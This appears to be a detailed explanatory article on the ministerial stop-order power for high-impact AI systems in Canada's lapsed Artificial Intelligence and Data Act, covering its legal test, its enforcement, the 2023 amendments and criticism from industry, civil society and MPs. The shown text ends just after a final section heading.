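# Canada's proposed ministerial orders to stop high-impact AI systems under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

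## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and which systems did it cover?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law that would have let a federal minister issue a stop order, requiring a company to stop using a "high-impact" AI system or offering it to others if its use posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Parliament never passed AIDA, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

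The scope of the stop order depended mostly on other parts of the act. Some, such as the definition of harm, were short and fairly clear. The government left others open in 2022, including the meaning of "high-impact", and tried to settle them a year and a half later.

### A short act inside a privacy bill

The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. Most of the bill concerned privacy. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced the federal rules on how businesses handle personal information. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties. AIDA took up only 16 pages of the bill (pages 85 to 100).

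According to *Regulating AI in Canada*, by the law professor Teresa Scassa (2023), the two privacy parts revived an earlier bill that died before the 2021 election, while AIDA was new and surprised many people because the government had not consulted the public about it. The prime minister's December 2021 instructions to the responsible minister had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international coordination and support for research and innovation.

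Bill C-27 finished second reading, when members of Parliament debate and vote on a bill's principle, on 24 April 2023. It then went to committee, and openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* page still lists it there.

Part 1 of AIDA regulated AI in the private sector and contained the Minister's powers, including the stop order. Part 2 created three crimes: building or running an AI system with personal information that the user knew or believed came from an offence, knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that went on to cause serious harm, and releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. Companies could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of their global revenue, whichever was greater, and individuals could go to prison. These crimes had their own legal tests and prosecutors, and the Minister could not use the regulatory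 powers in Part 1 to investigate them.

### Harm, bias and the people responsible

AIDA defined harm as something that happens to an individual, whether physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. Scassa contrasts this focus on individuals with the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the policy for AI inside federal departments, which also covers effects on communities and ecosystems. Under AIDA, a system that damaged public debate or a town's water supply would have caused "harm" only to the extent that particular people were hurt, lost money or had their property damaged.

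The government answered that many individuals can suffer the same harm at once. It made this point in the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, a plain-language guide to how it meant to apply the act. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology regulation, dates the guide to 13 March 2023, six weeks before the bill finished second reading. The government said that harm spread across a group would be more severe, and that vulnerable groups such as children might need specific protection. The definition stayed the same, even in the amendments the government proposed later in 2023.

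The other risk the act addressed was biased output, meaning content, or a decision, recommendation or prediction, that treated a person adversely and without justification on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex, or on a combination of grounds. The treatment could be direct or indirect, so output based on a stand-in for race could count. Output was exempt if it was meant to reduce a group's disadvantage and did so. The companion document uses lending as an example of justification. A lender could use income, which often correlates with race and gender, because it is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. This would not have been justified if the system amplified the correlation or produced unfair results for specific people on those grounds.

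Most of AIDA's duties covered harm and biased output together. The stop order did not: its test mentioned harm only.

The minister could issue the order to any person "responsible" for a high-impact system. Under section 5, a person was responsible if, in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce, they designed or developed the system, made it available for use or managed its operation. "Person" included partnerships, joint ventures, trusts and other legal entities. Someone who only used a system that another company ran was not responsible for it.

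Several companies could therefore answer for one system. The companion document works through an example:

- A university researcher publishes a new model. AIDA imposes nothing on the researcher, because this is not a commercial activity and a model alone is not a complete AI system.
- Firm A trains that model on its own data, turns it into a high-impact system and puts it on the market. Firm A has to meet the requirements for developing the system and making it available.
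- Firm B puts the system to work in its own business. Firm B has to monitor it, check that the use is appropriate given the limits that Firm A documented, and publish a description of it.

Under the wording of section 5, both firms could have been subject to a stop order, but the researcher could not. For the same reason, the rules on making systems available did not cover open-source models, but they did cover a fully working high-impact system, even if its maker gave it away.

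### The trade power and the exclusions

AIDA repeats the phrase "international or interprovincial trade and commerce" for constitutional reasons. Canada divides lawmaking between Parliament and the provinces, and the federal government based AIDA's regulatory part on Parliament's power over trade. Scassa notes that the existing federal privacy law for businesses applies only to commercial activity for the same reason, and that it faced constitutional challenges early on. AIDA therefore appears to have left systems that a firm built, sold and used entirely within one province for that province to regulate.

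Section 3 of the act also excluded federal government institutions, as defined in the Privacy Act. It separately excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (the domestic intelligence agency) or the Communications Security Establishment (which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity). This second exclusion depended on control, not ownership, so it could cover a private contractor's system if the military directed the work. Cabinet could extend it by regulation to other federal or provincial departments and agencies.

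The government defended these exclusions by saying that public bodies already have stricter human rights obligations under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that the Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs federal departments' use of AI. AIDA would still have applied to high-impact systems that companies sold across borders to police forces, courts and health authorities, according to a letter and explanatory guide that the industry minister sent to a parliamentary committee (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). A police force's supplier would therefore have had duties under the act, even though the force itself would not.

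### What counted as high-impact

The 2022 text defined a high-impact system as one that met "the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". Cabinet would have written those regulations after the act passed. Until it did, no system could have counted as high-impact, so the Minister could not have ordered any system stopped on that basis. In the companion document, the government planned to spend six months consulting on regulations, twelve drafting them, three consulting on the drafts and three more bringing them into force, so AIDA would apply no earlier than 2025.

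The companion document gave some idea of what the criteria would look like. The government listed seven factors that it considered important:

- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights, from unintended consequences as well as from the intended purpose;
- how severe the potential harm was;
- how widely people used the system;
- what harm had already happened;
- whether people could realistically opt out;
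- the age of those affected, and any economic or social imbalance;
- how well another law already dealt with the risk.

It also listed kinds of system that might count as high-impact, such as tools that screen people for jobs or credit, biometric identification, online recommendation systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and safety-critical systems like self-driving cars and hospital triage software. None of this was binding, so a company reading the bill in 2023 could reasonably guess whether its product would be high-impact but could not be sure. This vagueness became a common complaint.

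The government responded with the 2023 amendments, which François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, sent to the House of Commons industry committee on 28 November 2023. Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be said to fall within a class listed in a schedule to the act. There were seven classes:

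1. **Employment:** decisions about recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion, training, transfer or dismissal.
2. **Services:** decisions about whether to provide a service to an individual, what type to provide, at what cost, and who gets priority.
3. **Biometrics:** processing biometric information to identify people, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind. Checking someone's identity with their consent did not count.
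4. **Content moderation:** moderating or ranking what people see on online platforms, including search engines and social media.
5. **Health care and emergency services:** uses in either field, except in medical devices, which Health Canada already reviews.
6. **Courts:** use by a court or administrative body in deciding something about a party to a case.
7. **Policing:** helping police and other peace officers carry out their law enforcement duties.

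Employment and services came first because the government saw protection from discrimination as the core of AIDA, and AI can repeat old patterns of discrimination without the people affected finding out. Content moderation was included for its cumulative effect on society, even where no single decision does much damage. The court and policing classes covered sensitive public uses by regulating the companies that supply the tools.

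The list was clearer than the 2022 text but still broad. Read literally, the services class covers any AI that helps set the price of a service for an individual customer, which includes much ordinary commerce. The government said obligations would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need very little mitigation. Surprisingly, self-driving cars have no class of their own in the schedule, although the companion document gave them as an example of a safety-critical system. Cabinet could have added one, since the amendments allowed it to add, change or remove classes by regulation after considering how severe the possible effects were, who was likely to experience them and whether other laws already regulated the use adequately.

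A schedule of uses fits poorly with AI systems that have no particular use, such as general chatbots, so the amendments dealt with these separately as general-purpose systems. The definition covered any AI system designed so that it suited, or could be adapted to, a wide range of fields, purposes and activities, including uses not foreseen during development. Before release, these systems would have had to meet their own set of duties, including an assessment by a qualified third party and best efforts to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video identifiable. A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. The department expected many providers to take steps to prevent their general-purpose systems from being used for high-impact purposes, but a provider that intended such a use would have had to meet both sets of duties. The committee never adopted any of these amendments,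 so the 2022 wording remained the official text of the bill.

### Duties, the Minister and the Commissioner

Under the 2022 text, anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and biased output, and then monitor whether people followed those measures and whether the measures worked. They also had to keep records of what they had done and why. Companies that offered or operated high-impact systems had to publish plain-language descriptions of them, and anyone responsible for such a system had to notify the Minister "as soon as feasible" if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Regulations would have supplied most of the detail, including the meaning of "material harm". The Minister could demand the records, require an audit if there were reasonable grounds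 to believe that a company had broken the rules, and order the company to act on the audit's findings. A notice of material harm would probably have been the Minister's first sign that a stop order might be needed.

"The Minister" meant whichever federal cabinet member the government designated or, if it designated nobody, the Minister of Industry. The Minister of Industry also promotes Canada's AI industry, and critics later objected to the same minister promoting and regulating AI. The government had chosen this arrangement deliberately, arguing in the companion document that AI regulation was so new that enforcement decisions would shape policy, and that the Minister should handle both in the early years.

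The bill also allowed the Minister to appoint a senior official in the Minister's own department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. Under section 33, the Commissioner's role was "to assist the Minister", so the office was less independent than its title suggests. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* lists monitoring companies' compliance and ordering third-party audits as part of the Commissioner's work, but the Commissioner had only the enforcement powers that the Minister chose to delegate. The Minister could delegate any power in Part 1 of AIDA except the power to make regulations, so a departmental official could have issued a stop order.

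## When could the minister order a system stopped, and how would the order have worked?

Section 17 of AIDA, in the House of Commons of Canada's 2022 text, would have let the Minister order anyone responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or making it available. The Minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that using the system "gives rise to a serious risk of imminent harm". The section's only other subsection dealt with how quickly the order would take effect.

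### The test in the 2022 text

The Minister, or the Commissioner if the Minister delegated the power, could order a system stopped without prior approval from a court or tribunal. Section 17 used the word "may", so the Minister had no duty to act.

The order could apply to a system's developers as well as the companies that offered or operated it, but it could only require them to stop using the system and stop making it available. Section 17 gave the Minister no power to make them delete the system, fix it, contact its users or retrieve copies. A developer could probably have kept repairing a stopped system in its own lab.

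"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a common standard in Canadian law. In *Mugesera v. Canada*, a 2005 immigration case, the Supreme Court of Canada explained that the standard requires more than suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities, and that the belief must have an objective basis in compelling and credible information. The Minister therefore could not have ordered a system stopped because of a rumour, but would not have had to prove the danger to the standard a plaintiff must meet in a lawsuit.

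AIDA defined "harm" but not "serious" or "imminent". The ordinary meaning of "imminent" rules out slow damage, such as a recommendation system that gradually worsens teenagers' mental health, and dangers that might appear in some future use. "Serious" described the risk, not the harm, so a strong chance of a fairly modest loss might have qualified. Other powers in the act had easier tests, such as the Minister's power to demand certain records if use of a system "could result in harm or biased output".

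Section 17 covered only harm, while section 8's duty to reduce risks and section 14's power to demand records covered both harm and biased output. The Minister could therefore have stopped a discriminatory system only if it also posed a serious risk of imminent harm, such as financial loss.

The Minister also did not need to suspect that anyone had broken the rules, unlike with an order to audit or fix a system. This makes sense in an emergency, when there may be no time to work out who is at fault, but it meant that a company could follow every rule in AIDA and still have to take its product off the market.

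### From order to enforcement

The second subsection exempted stop orders from sections 3 and 9 of the Government of Canada's *Statutory Instruments Act* (2015), which sets out how federal regulations come into force. Under section 3, whoever proposes a regulation must send three copies in both official languages to the Clerk of the Privy Council, the most senior federal public servant. The Clerk and the Deputy Minister of Justice then check, among other things, that the parent law authorizes the regulation and that the regulation is not an unusual or unexpected use of the power. Section 9 generally prevents a regulation from taking effect before the Clerk registers it.

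Without the exemption, a company might have argued that a stop order was legally a regulation and had no force until officials finished these steps. The exemption meant that the order could bind the company immediately, but it also removed an outside legal check before the order took effect.

Despite the exemption, the government might have had to publish a stop order afterwards, if the order counted as a regulation. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports cabinet, lists three basic requirements for regulations: legal examination, registration and publication in the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal. The exemption removed the examination and the wait for registration, but not registration or publication. Section 21 of AIDA excluded the Minister's other orders from the Statutory Instruments Act completely, but did not mention stop orders. An order addressed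 to a single company may well not have counted as a regulation.

Section 19 required the company to comply. If it refused, section 20 let the Minister file a certified copy of the order in the Federal Court without a hearing, which made it enforceable as an order of that court. A company that still refused would have risked contempt of court, which can lead to fines or imprisonment.

AIDA's own penalties did not clearly cover disobeying a stop order. Section 30 made it an offence to break sections 6 to 12, which contained companies' main duties. The maximum fine for a company was $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The duty to obey orders was in section 19, so this offence did not cover it. Section 30 also made it an offence to obstruct the Minister. A prosecutor might have tried to treat open defiance as obstruction, but the section did not mention orders.

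Section 29 would have let cabinet create administrative penalties by regulation, including for breaches of section 19, and count each day of defiance as a separate violation. However, the Government of Canada's companion document said it planned to introduce these penalties only once the regulatory framework had matured. The document also gives the example of a firm that could be prosecuted for refusing to meet a regulatory obligation "even after receiving a Ministerial order". The offence in that example is the failure to meet the original obligation, so the example does not cover a company that met all its obligations and then ignored a stop order.

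A company that disobeyed a stop order might still have faced charges under other criminal law. The Criminal Code has a general offence of disobeying a lawful order, but it does not apply where the law expressly provides another punishment or procedure, and a court might have treated filing the order in the Federal Court as such a procedure. If the company kept offering the system and someone was seriously injured, the stop order would also have been strong evidence that the company knew about the danger. The company could then have been prosecuted for AIDA's separate crime of knowingly or recklessly releasing a harmful system.

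Section 28 would also have allowed the Minister to warn the public by publishing information obtained under AIDA, if there was a serious risk of imminent harm and publication was essential to prevent it. The Minister would not have needed to notify the company or get its consent, but could not have published personal information or confidential business information. This power covered any AI system, so the Minister could have warned people about some systems that section 17 did not allow the Minister to stop because they were not high-impact.

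### What section 17 left out

Section 17 did not require the Minister to give the company notice, hear its side or provide written reasons. It set no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming. It gave the company no right of appeal, and the bill's new tribunal would have heard only privacy cases. Cabinet could perhaps have filled some of these gaps through its general power to make regulations, but was not required to.

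A company could still have asked the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a federal official acted lawfully. It would normally have had 30 days to apply. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Vavilov*, courts usually ask whether a decision was reasonable, meaning that its reasoning is coherent and fits the law and the evidence. The judge would not have decided from scratch whether the system was dangerous. If a decision is unreasonable, the court usually cancels it and sends it back to the official who made it.

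The judge would also have considered whether the process was fair. Courts accept that officials sometimes have to act before hearing from the people affected, so a company might have had little right to advance notice of an order in a genuine emergency. But the company could have pointed out that section 28 expressly allowed the Minister to publish a warning without notifying it, while section 17 had no similar wording. This difference suggests that ordinary fairness rules still applied to orders under section 17.

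Applying for judicial review would not have paused the order. The company would have needed a stay, which required showing that it had a serious case, that it would suffer irreparable harm while waiting, and that the balance of convenience favoured a pause. The last of these would have been hard to show against a minister with credible evidence that people were about to get hurt. A small company with one product might have run out of money before the court ruled.

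### How product recalls compare

Canada already had a law with a similar power and more safeguards. Under the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which took effect in 2011, the Minister of Health can order a company to recall a product if the Minister believes it could endanger health or safety. Mondaq's *Involved with Consumer Products in Canada* notes that the government had no such recall power before. The act covers potential hazards as well as imminent ones, but not purely economic loss, which AIDA would have covered.

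The Minister of Health can also order a company to stop activities such as selling or transporting a product, or to take any other measure needed to deal with the danger. These orders can therefore be much more specific than a stop order under AIDA. A recall can also reach products that customers have already bought. According to Mondaq's *The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act*, two earlier versions of the legislation left the power to order these other measures to inspectors, but the final act gave it to the Minister.

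A recall order must be in writing and give reasons. Under the act, the company then has seven days to request a review in writing, with its grounds and evidence, including evidence that the original decision-maker did not consider. The review officer cannot be the person who made the order, and can consider questions of fact or of mixed fact and law, but not purely legal ones. The order normally stays in force during the review, and the officer can confirm, change or cancel it.

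This review lets a company argue quickly that the facts are wrong, without going to court and without leaving a dangerous product on sale. It is not fully independent, since the Minister chooses the review officers, but AIDA had no similar review. The product safety act also has clearer penalties. The law firm TDS's *How the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act Will Change Your Business* gives maximums of $5 million in fines and two years in prison, and defying an order is itself an offence.

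### What the 2023 amendments changed

The amendments changed when the Minister could act and against whom, but did not close these procedural gaps. The motions from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada changed the test to "a risk of imminent and serious harm".

Moving the word "serious" from the risk to the harm would have made some systems harder to stop and others easier. Under the 2022 wording, a billing system almost certain to overcharge thousands of customers by $20 next week arguably posed a serious risk of imminent economic loss. Under the 2023 wording, the Minister would have had to show that the harm itself was serious, perhaps by adding up everyone's losses. If a system had a small chance of killing someone tomorrow, the company could have argued under the 2022 wording that the risk was too small to be "serious". Under the 2023 wording, the harm clearly qualified,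 and the amendment set no minimum level of risk. The motions did not define serious harm, but the department's guide gives death and bodily harm as examples.

The government did not update the public warning power in section 28 to match the stop order power, so the two would have had slightly different tests. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's comparison of the original and amended versions, shows section 28 with its original wording.

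The new section 17 also covered general-purpose systems, so the Minister could have stopped a general chatbot without first showing that it was high-impact. The order could have gone to a company that made the system available or managed its operations, but no longer to one that had only designed or developed it.

A separate power in section 16(b) would have let the Minister stop an AI system because of a breach, even without imminent harm. The Minister had to be satisfied that it was "not possible in the circumstances" to bring the company into compliance or remedy the breach. Unlike the 2022 version of section 16, section 16(b) did not require an audit first. It applied to any AI system covered by the act, so the Minister could have used it to enforce even the rule that a chatbot must tell people it is not human when they might think it is.

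Companies would have had to stop dangerous systems themselves, too. Sections 8.2(1)(e) and 11(1)(g) applied to anyone managing the operations of a general-purpose or high-impact system. If they had reasonable grounds to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm were not working, they had to investigate. If the suspicion was correct, they had to:

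- cease the system's operations until new or modified safeguards were in place;
- send a report to the Commissioner;
- notify the Commissioner when the system started running again.

The department's guide includes near misses, where serious harm could have happened but luck or outside intervention prevented it. The threshold was lower than for a ministerial order because the operator had to investigate once it had grounds to suspect a problem, even if the danger was not imminent. However, the operator judged its own system and could restart it without permission. The offence in section 30, which the amendments did not change, covered sections 8.2 and 11. An operator could therefore be prosecuted for failing to halt a dangerous system, even though defying the Minister's stop order was still not a specific offence.

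The amendments split enforcement between the Commissioner and the Minister. The Commissioner would investigate, with new powers to enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems during an audit. The Minister would decide whether to order a fix or a stop. The Minister could ask for an audit, but the Commissioner would have to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to. This gave the Commissioner some independence, although the office would stay inside the department. The split was also easy to undo, because the Minister could still delegate the stop power to the Commissioner and would take over the Commissioner's powers if nobody held the post.

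The Minister could stop a system that complied with the rules, but the Commissioner could audit only where a breach was suspected or likely. The amendments also removed the power in the 2022 bill to demand records on the ground that a system could cause harm. For a dangerous system that broke no rules, the Minister would have had to rely more on incident reports, complaints and outside testing.

### A chatbot, a hiring tool and a downloaded model

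Suppose a company offers a health-advice chatbot across Canada. After an update, it starts telling people with signs of a stroke, such as a drooping face and slurred speech, to rest and see a doctor in the morning. Waiting can cause permanent brain damage or death. An emergency doctor sees two patients who followed the advice and reports it.

Under the 2022 text, the Minister would first have needed regulations that made the chatbot high-impact, which was likely but not certain. The company would have had to notify the Minister of the danger, and the Minister could have demanded its records. The test for a stop order looks easy to meet because the harm is physical, someone else could ask about the same symptoms at any moment, and officials could confirm the problem by typing in the symptoms and reading the answers. A pharmacy chain that ran the chatbot on its own website could also have received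 an order.

The company might then reverse the update within two days, removing the reason for the order. Section 17 had no procedure for ending the order, so the company would have had to ask the Minister to withdraw it and, if the Minister refused, go to court.

The department gave online health advice as an example of a high-impact use under the 2023 version. A chatbot sold specifically to diagnose strokes might have been Health Canada's responsibility instead, because of the exception for medical devices. A general chatbot that people asked about their symptoms would have counted as a general-purpose system, which the Minister could also have stopped.

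The company would have had to act before the Minister did. Once the doctor's report gave it reason to suspect serious harm, it would have had to investigate and, if the report was right, shut the chatbot down until it had a fix. The same duty would have applied after a near miss, such as a patient's wife ignoring the chatbot and calling an ambulance in time. The Minister's order would have been a backup in case the company denied the problem or moved too slowly. The order could also have been narrower than in 2022, because section 10.2 would have treated an update that might weaken a high-impact system's safeguards as a legally distinct system. The Minister could therefore have stopped the new version and left the old one running.

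A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men is a harder case, because section 17 did not directly cover biased output in either version. Under the 2022 version, the Minister could have argued that rejected applicants faced imminent economic loss, and the companion document does mention economic harm from screening tools. But a rejected applicant might not have got the job anyway, and the 2023 wording would also have required the loss to be serious. The more natural route in the 2022 version was an audit followed by an order to fix the tool. In the 2023 version, section 16(b) would have let the Minister stop the tool if it could not be fixed, for instance because the company did not know how to remove the bias.

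The stop order would have been weakest against a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, were already on thousands of computers. The government did not regard a model alone as a complete AI system, so section 17 of the 2022 bill probably would not have applied to the model's developer. The 2023 amendments added rules for models that developers offered for use in high-impact systems, but both stop powers still covered only systems. Even if the Minister could have made the developer take the model down, existing copies would have kept working. The Minister could have ordered businesses to stop offering or operating high-impact systems built on the model, one business at a time. The Minister could not have ordered people running the model privately to stop, though a public warning under section 28 might have persuaded some of them to do so.

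## What did industry, civil society and parliamentarians object to?

Most critics of AIDA objected to the act as a whole, and few addressed the stop order. They complained about the Minister's conflict of interest, undefined terms, the burden on business, gaps in coverage and a lack of consultation. Some of these complaints also apply to the stop order, but others apply less because section 17, which provided for it, had a stricter test than most of the act.

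### Objections to the stop order itself

The most direct critic was Barry Sookman (2023), a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault. In January 2023 he noted that section 17 did not mention bias and that AIDA gave companies no right of appeal, whereas product safety law lets a company ask for a review of a recall. He also objected to the Minister's "unfettered discretion" to impose penalties and prohibit systems. For stop orders, "unfettered" was an exaggeration, since the Minister needed reasonable grounds and a court could review the decision.

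Sookman repeated the complaint in a June paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024), an Ottawa think tank. By then the government had proposed its amendments, which still included no appeal. He warned that the industry department could write the rules and then enforce them with "shut-down orders" and fines. He did not propose an appeal procedure or a narrower test for the orders, but mainly advised Canada to wait and follow the United States, the United Kingdom and other trading partners.

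The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) did not mention section 17, the stop-order power, in its brief of 1 March 2024. Its closest request concerned the Commissioner's audits, where it wanted orders to be technically feasible and to use the least restrictive means of showing compliance. It also wanted the Minister to notify and consult a company before publishing information about it under section 28, the public warning power, because it feared that the Minister might release sensitive business information. Section 28 already ruled out publishing confidential business information.

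Scassa described section 17 in her article without criticising it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft did not mention stop orders in their opening statements to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 7 February 2024 (*Evidence Number 109*, 2024). Companies may have worried more about duties that would apply every day than about an emergency power they never expected to face.

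### A regulator inside the industry department

Scassa objected that the department responsible for growing Canada's AI industry would also write and enforce AIDA's rules. The Commissioner would have had no security of tenure. AIDA provided for an advisory committee, but the Minister could decide whether to publish its advice. Scassa wanted the government to consider giving the job to a new or existing independent agency.

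The technology policy researcher Christelle Tessono said of the Commissioner's office, "It's not independent" (Hemmadi, 2023, *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work—or a do-over*). Sam Andrey, who runs the Dais, a Toronto think tank, asked how members of the public could complain and whether the Commissioner could investigate without a complaint.

Opposition MPs were also concerned about how much power one minister would hold. In the second-reading debate of 28 November 2022 (openparliament.ca), the Conservative MP Dan Albas said that giving a single minister so many regulations was "too much", and that Parliament should set the parameters.

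A senior government official told Hemmadi that not every regulator reports to Parliament, citing the commissioners of competition and patents. The official said that having the AI commissioner in the department would keep enforcement close to policy work. The competition example is imperfect because the Commissioner of Competition investigates companies but generally has to ask a separate tribunal to order them to stop, while AIDA would have let the Minister issue the order directly.

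The government responded more fully in the 2023 amendments, which moved investigations from the Minister to the Commissioner. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged in its guide to the amendments that some stakeholders saw a conflict between enforcement and the department's economic priorities. It said the changes would let the Commissioner carry out key functions independently, while the Minister would keep the power to order companies to act.

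This only partly answers the objection. Suppose a Minister has spent a year persuading a company to build a research lab in Canada, and the Commissioner then finds that the company's product is dangerous. The Minister would still decide whether to stop the product, and section 17 would not require the Minister to issue an order. The conflict of interest would matter most when the Minister did nothing. The amendments also required the Commissioner to publish an annual report on enforcement. The report might embarrass a Minister who ignored warnings, but it would come too late to prevent imminent harm.

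Among business critics, the Chamber wanted the Commissioner to be independent of the department, and Sookman wrote that the amendments did nothing to achieve this. Accountability to Parliament is a reason to leave such a drastic decision to an elected minister, but it does not explain why that should be the minister who promotes the industry.

### Undefined terms

Critics from very different camps complained that the government had left too much of AIDA to regulations. Sookman called it "a box of morphable puzzle pieces" with no picture on the box. He argued that the definition of an AI system could cover basic cruise control, and that "harm" could include a robot vacuum cleaner knocking over a flower pot. Scassa, in a blog post that Sookman quoted, compared the enforcement scheme to a rough draft on a cocktail napkin.

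The missing details also worried companies and opposition MPs. At the House industry committee's meeting 94, in autumn 2023, a Bloc Québécois member said that people in the industry had expressed "a great deal of unease" about them, according to openparliament.ca. At meeting 109, on 7 February 2024, the Conservative MP Rick Perkins complained that the original bill had left everything except the penalties to regulation. He said "they knew how to penalize something they couldn't define in the bill".

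The government called its approach "agile", meaning it could update regulations faster than Parliament could amend a law. Scassa replied that agile regulation depends on a regulator that can experiment and learn, for example by testing new products with companies under supervision. She also warned that the regulations might never arrive. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law included a right for individuals to sue, but 12 years later the government still had not written the regulations needed to bring that right into effect. A similar delay under the 2022 version of AIDA would have left the stop order unusable.

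The government made an early attempt to reassure people with its companion document of March 2023. Sookman (2023) dismissed it in *AIDA Companion Document* as an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. The government went further that November by proposing the schedule of seven high-impact classes. In his letter to the committee, Champagne said requests for more clarity had been the most consistent feedback on the bill.

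The schedule made AIDA clearer, but critics then said it covered too much. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services asked at meeting 109 whether autocorrect would count as high-impact if a police officer used it to fill out a traffic ticket. She also pointed out that video-call software uses AI, even if a company uses it only to hold job interviews. The department had said low-risk uses would need little mitigation, but Sookman and the Chamber noted that this guidance had no legal force.

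Rachel Curran of Meta preferred the original text to the amendments, which she said took positions on questions that governments were still discussing. She argued that a vague bill would have let Canada settle the details later, in line with other countries. Sookman wanted Parliament to have more control over those details and told the committee that AIDA was an affront to parliamentary sovereignty. According to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told*, he praised a British private member's bill that would have required Parliament to approve a minister's AI regulations.

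Google and Meta suggested a simpler fix, which was to apply AIDA only where there was a risk of *material* harm. Section 17 already required a risk of imminent and serious harm, so the breadth of the schedule mattered less for emergency stop orders. The video-call software might have needed extra paperwork, but the Minister could not have stopped it under section 17 without such a risk. The schedule's breadth mattered more for section 16(b), the amended power to stop a system over a breach that could not be fixed, because that power did not require any harm.

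### Cost and overreach

Businesses argued that these broad rules would be expensive and discourage companies from using AI. Foster said at meeting 109 that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, before any outside audit. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said that a restaurant chain using AI to manage its inventory would face the same requirements as a company using facial recognition. She offered the committee a comparison by the law firm Osler that gave 11 examples of AIDA going further than the European Union's AI Act.

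Some of the examples given at the hearing were weak. An inventory system did not obviously fall into any of the seven high-impact classes, so it would have faced heavy duties only if it counted as a general-purpose system. Perkins worried that a seafood company in his riding might be covered because it used AI to tell surf clams from scallops. A tool built for that one job would not have met the definition of a general-purpose system, which had to be "designed for use" in many fields.

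The companies had a stronger point about general-purpose systems that posed little risk. Sookman explained in his 2024 paper that the EU reserved its strictest rules for models that could pose systemic risks, initially those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. AIDA had no such threshold, although the amendments allowed different regulations for different types of general-purpose system.

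Curran also suggested that Meta might not launch some products in Canada. IT World Canada's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada* quotes her calling the compliance costs "incredibly high" but adding that companies like Meta could afford to meet high standards. She was more worried about smaller Canadian firms. At the same hearing, according to IT Business, she called AIDA "a pretty good bill" but warned that over-regulation could drive Meta's AI research out of Montreal. These predictions came from companies with a clear interest in lighter rules, and they were never tested because AIDA never took effect.

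The Chamber, Amazon and Microsoft objected to criminal penalties. The Chamber said no other country had tried to include them in its AI legislation, and wanted them limited to intentional and egregious uses that caused physical harm or serious fraud. It also asked for 24 months to prepare once the government had written a significant portion of the regulations.

Meta and the Chamber opposed the Commissioner's new powers to access companies' systems. The Chamber warned that remote access could become a back door for Canadian intelligence agencies and set a bad example for governments with poor human rights records. The amendments let the Commissioner enter a private system remotely only with the knowledge of its owner or the person in charge, and only for as long as the audit required. The Chamber also wanted user data and source code excluded, but the amendments did not exclude them.

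Sookman and the Chamber also thought the industry department was the wrong regulator for much of this work. They wanted banking regulators, for example, to oversee AI in banks, with the Commissioner providing expertise where needed. Under such a system, the health minister might have decided whether to stop a dangerous health-advice chatbot. This would have given the decision to people who knew the field and reduced the industry minister's conflict of interest.

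### Harms and users that AIDA left out

Civil society groups tended to argue that AIDA was too narrow. One of their main complaints was that it defined harm only as harm to individuals. In a September 2023 brief, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG, 2023) asked that the definition include harm to groups. Tessono pointed out that an AI tool can affect a whole community even when it is hard to show how it hurt any particular person.

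Scassa gave the example of a racially biased system. One person might lose a job, but the bias could also contribute to continued poverty and alienation across a community. These effects are harder to measure, and AIDA's focus on losses and injuries meant they could be overlooked. Andrey raised possible damage to democracy and the environment. Blair Attard-Frost, who researches AI governance at the University of Toronto, said that AIDA ignored workers whose jobs AI might replace or devalue, and artists whose work developers used without permission.

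The amendments addressed some of these objections by covering content moderation and requiring cabinet to consider social harms before changing the list of high-impact classes. But the definition of harm stayed the same, so the Minister still could not have used section 17 against a system that harmed only society at large.

Critics also objected that AIDA exempted the government. *Planned Obsolescence*, a report by the University of Ottawa technology law clinic CIPPIC, lists this among the act's most significant shortcomings. Albas called the exemption "the ultimate loophole" because cabinet could extend it to other public bodies.

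The government's reply that public bodies already had other rules to follow was weakest for National Defence. Scassa noted that the department's exclusion covered even software for ordinary tasks such as recruitment. The department had already hired a contractor in 2020 to provide AI for recruitment. The EU's draft law, by contrast, exempted only AI used exclusively for military purposes.

### Consultation and the calls to withdraw AIDA

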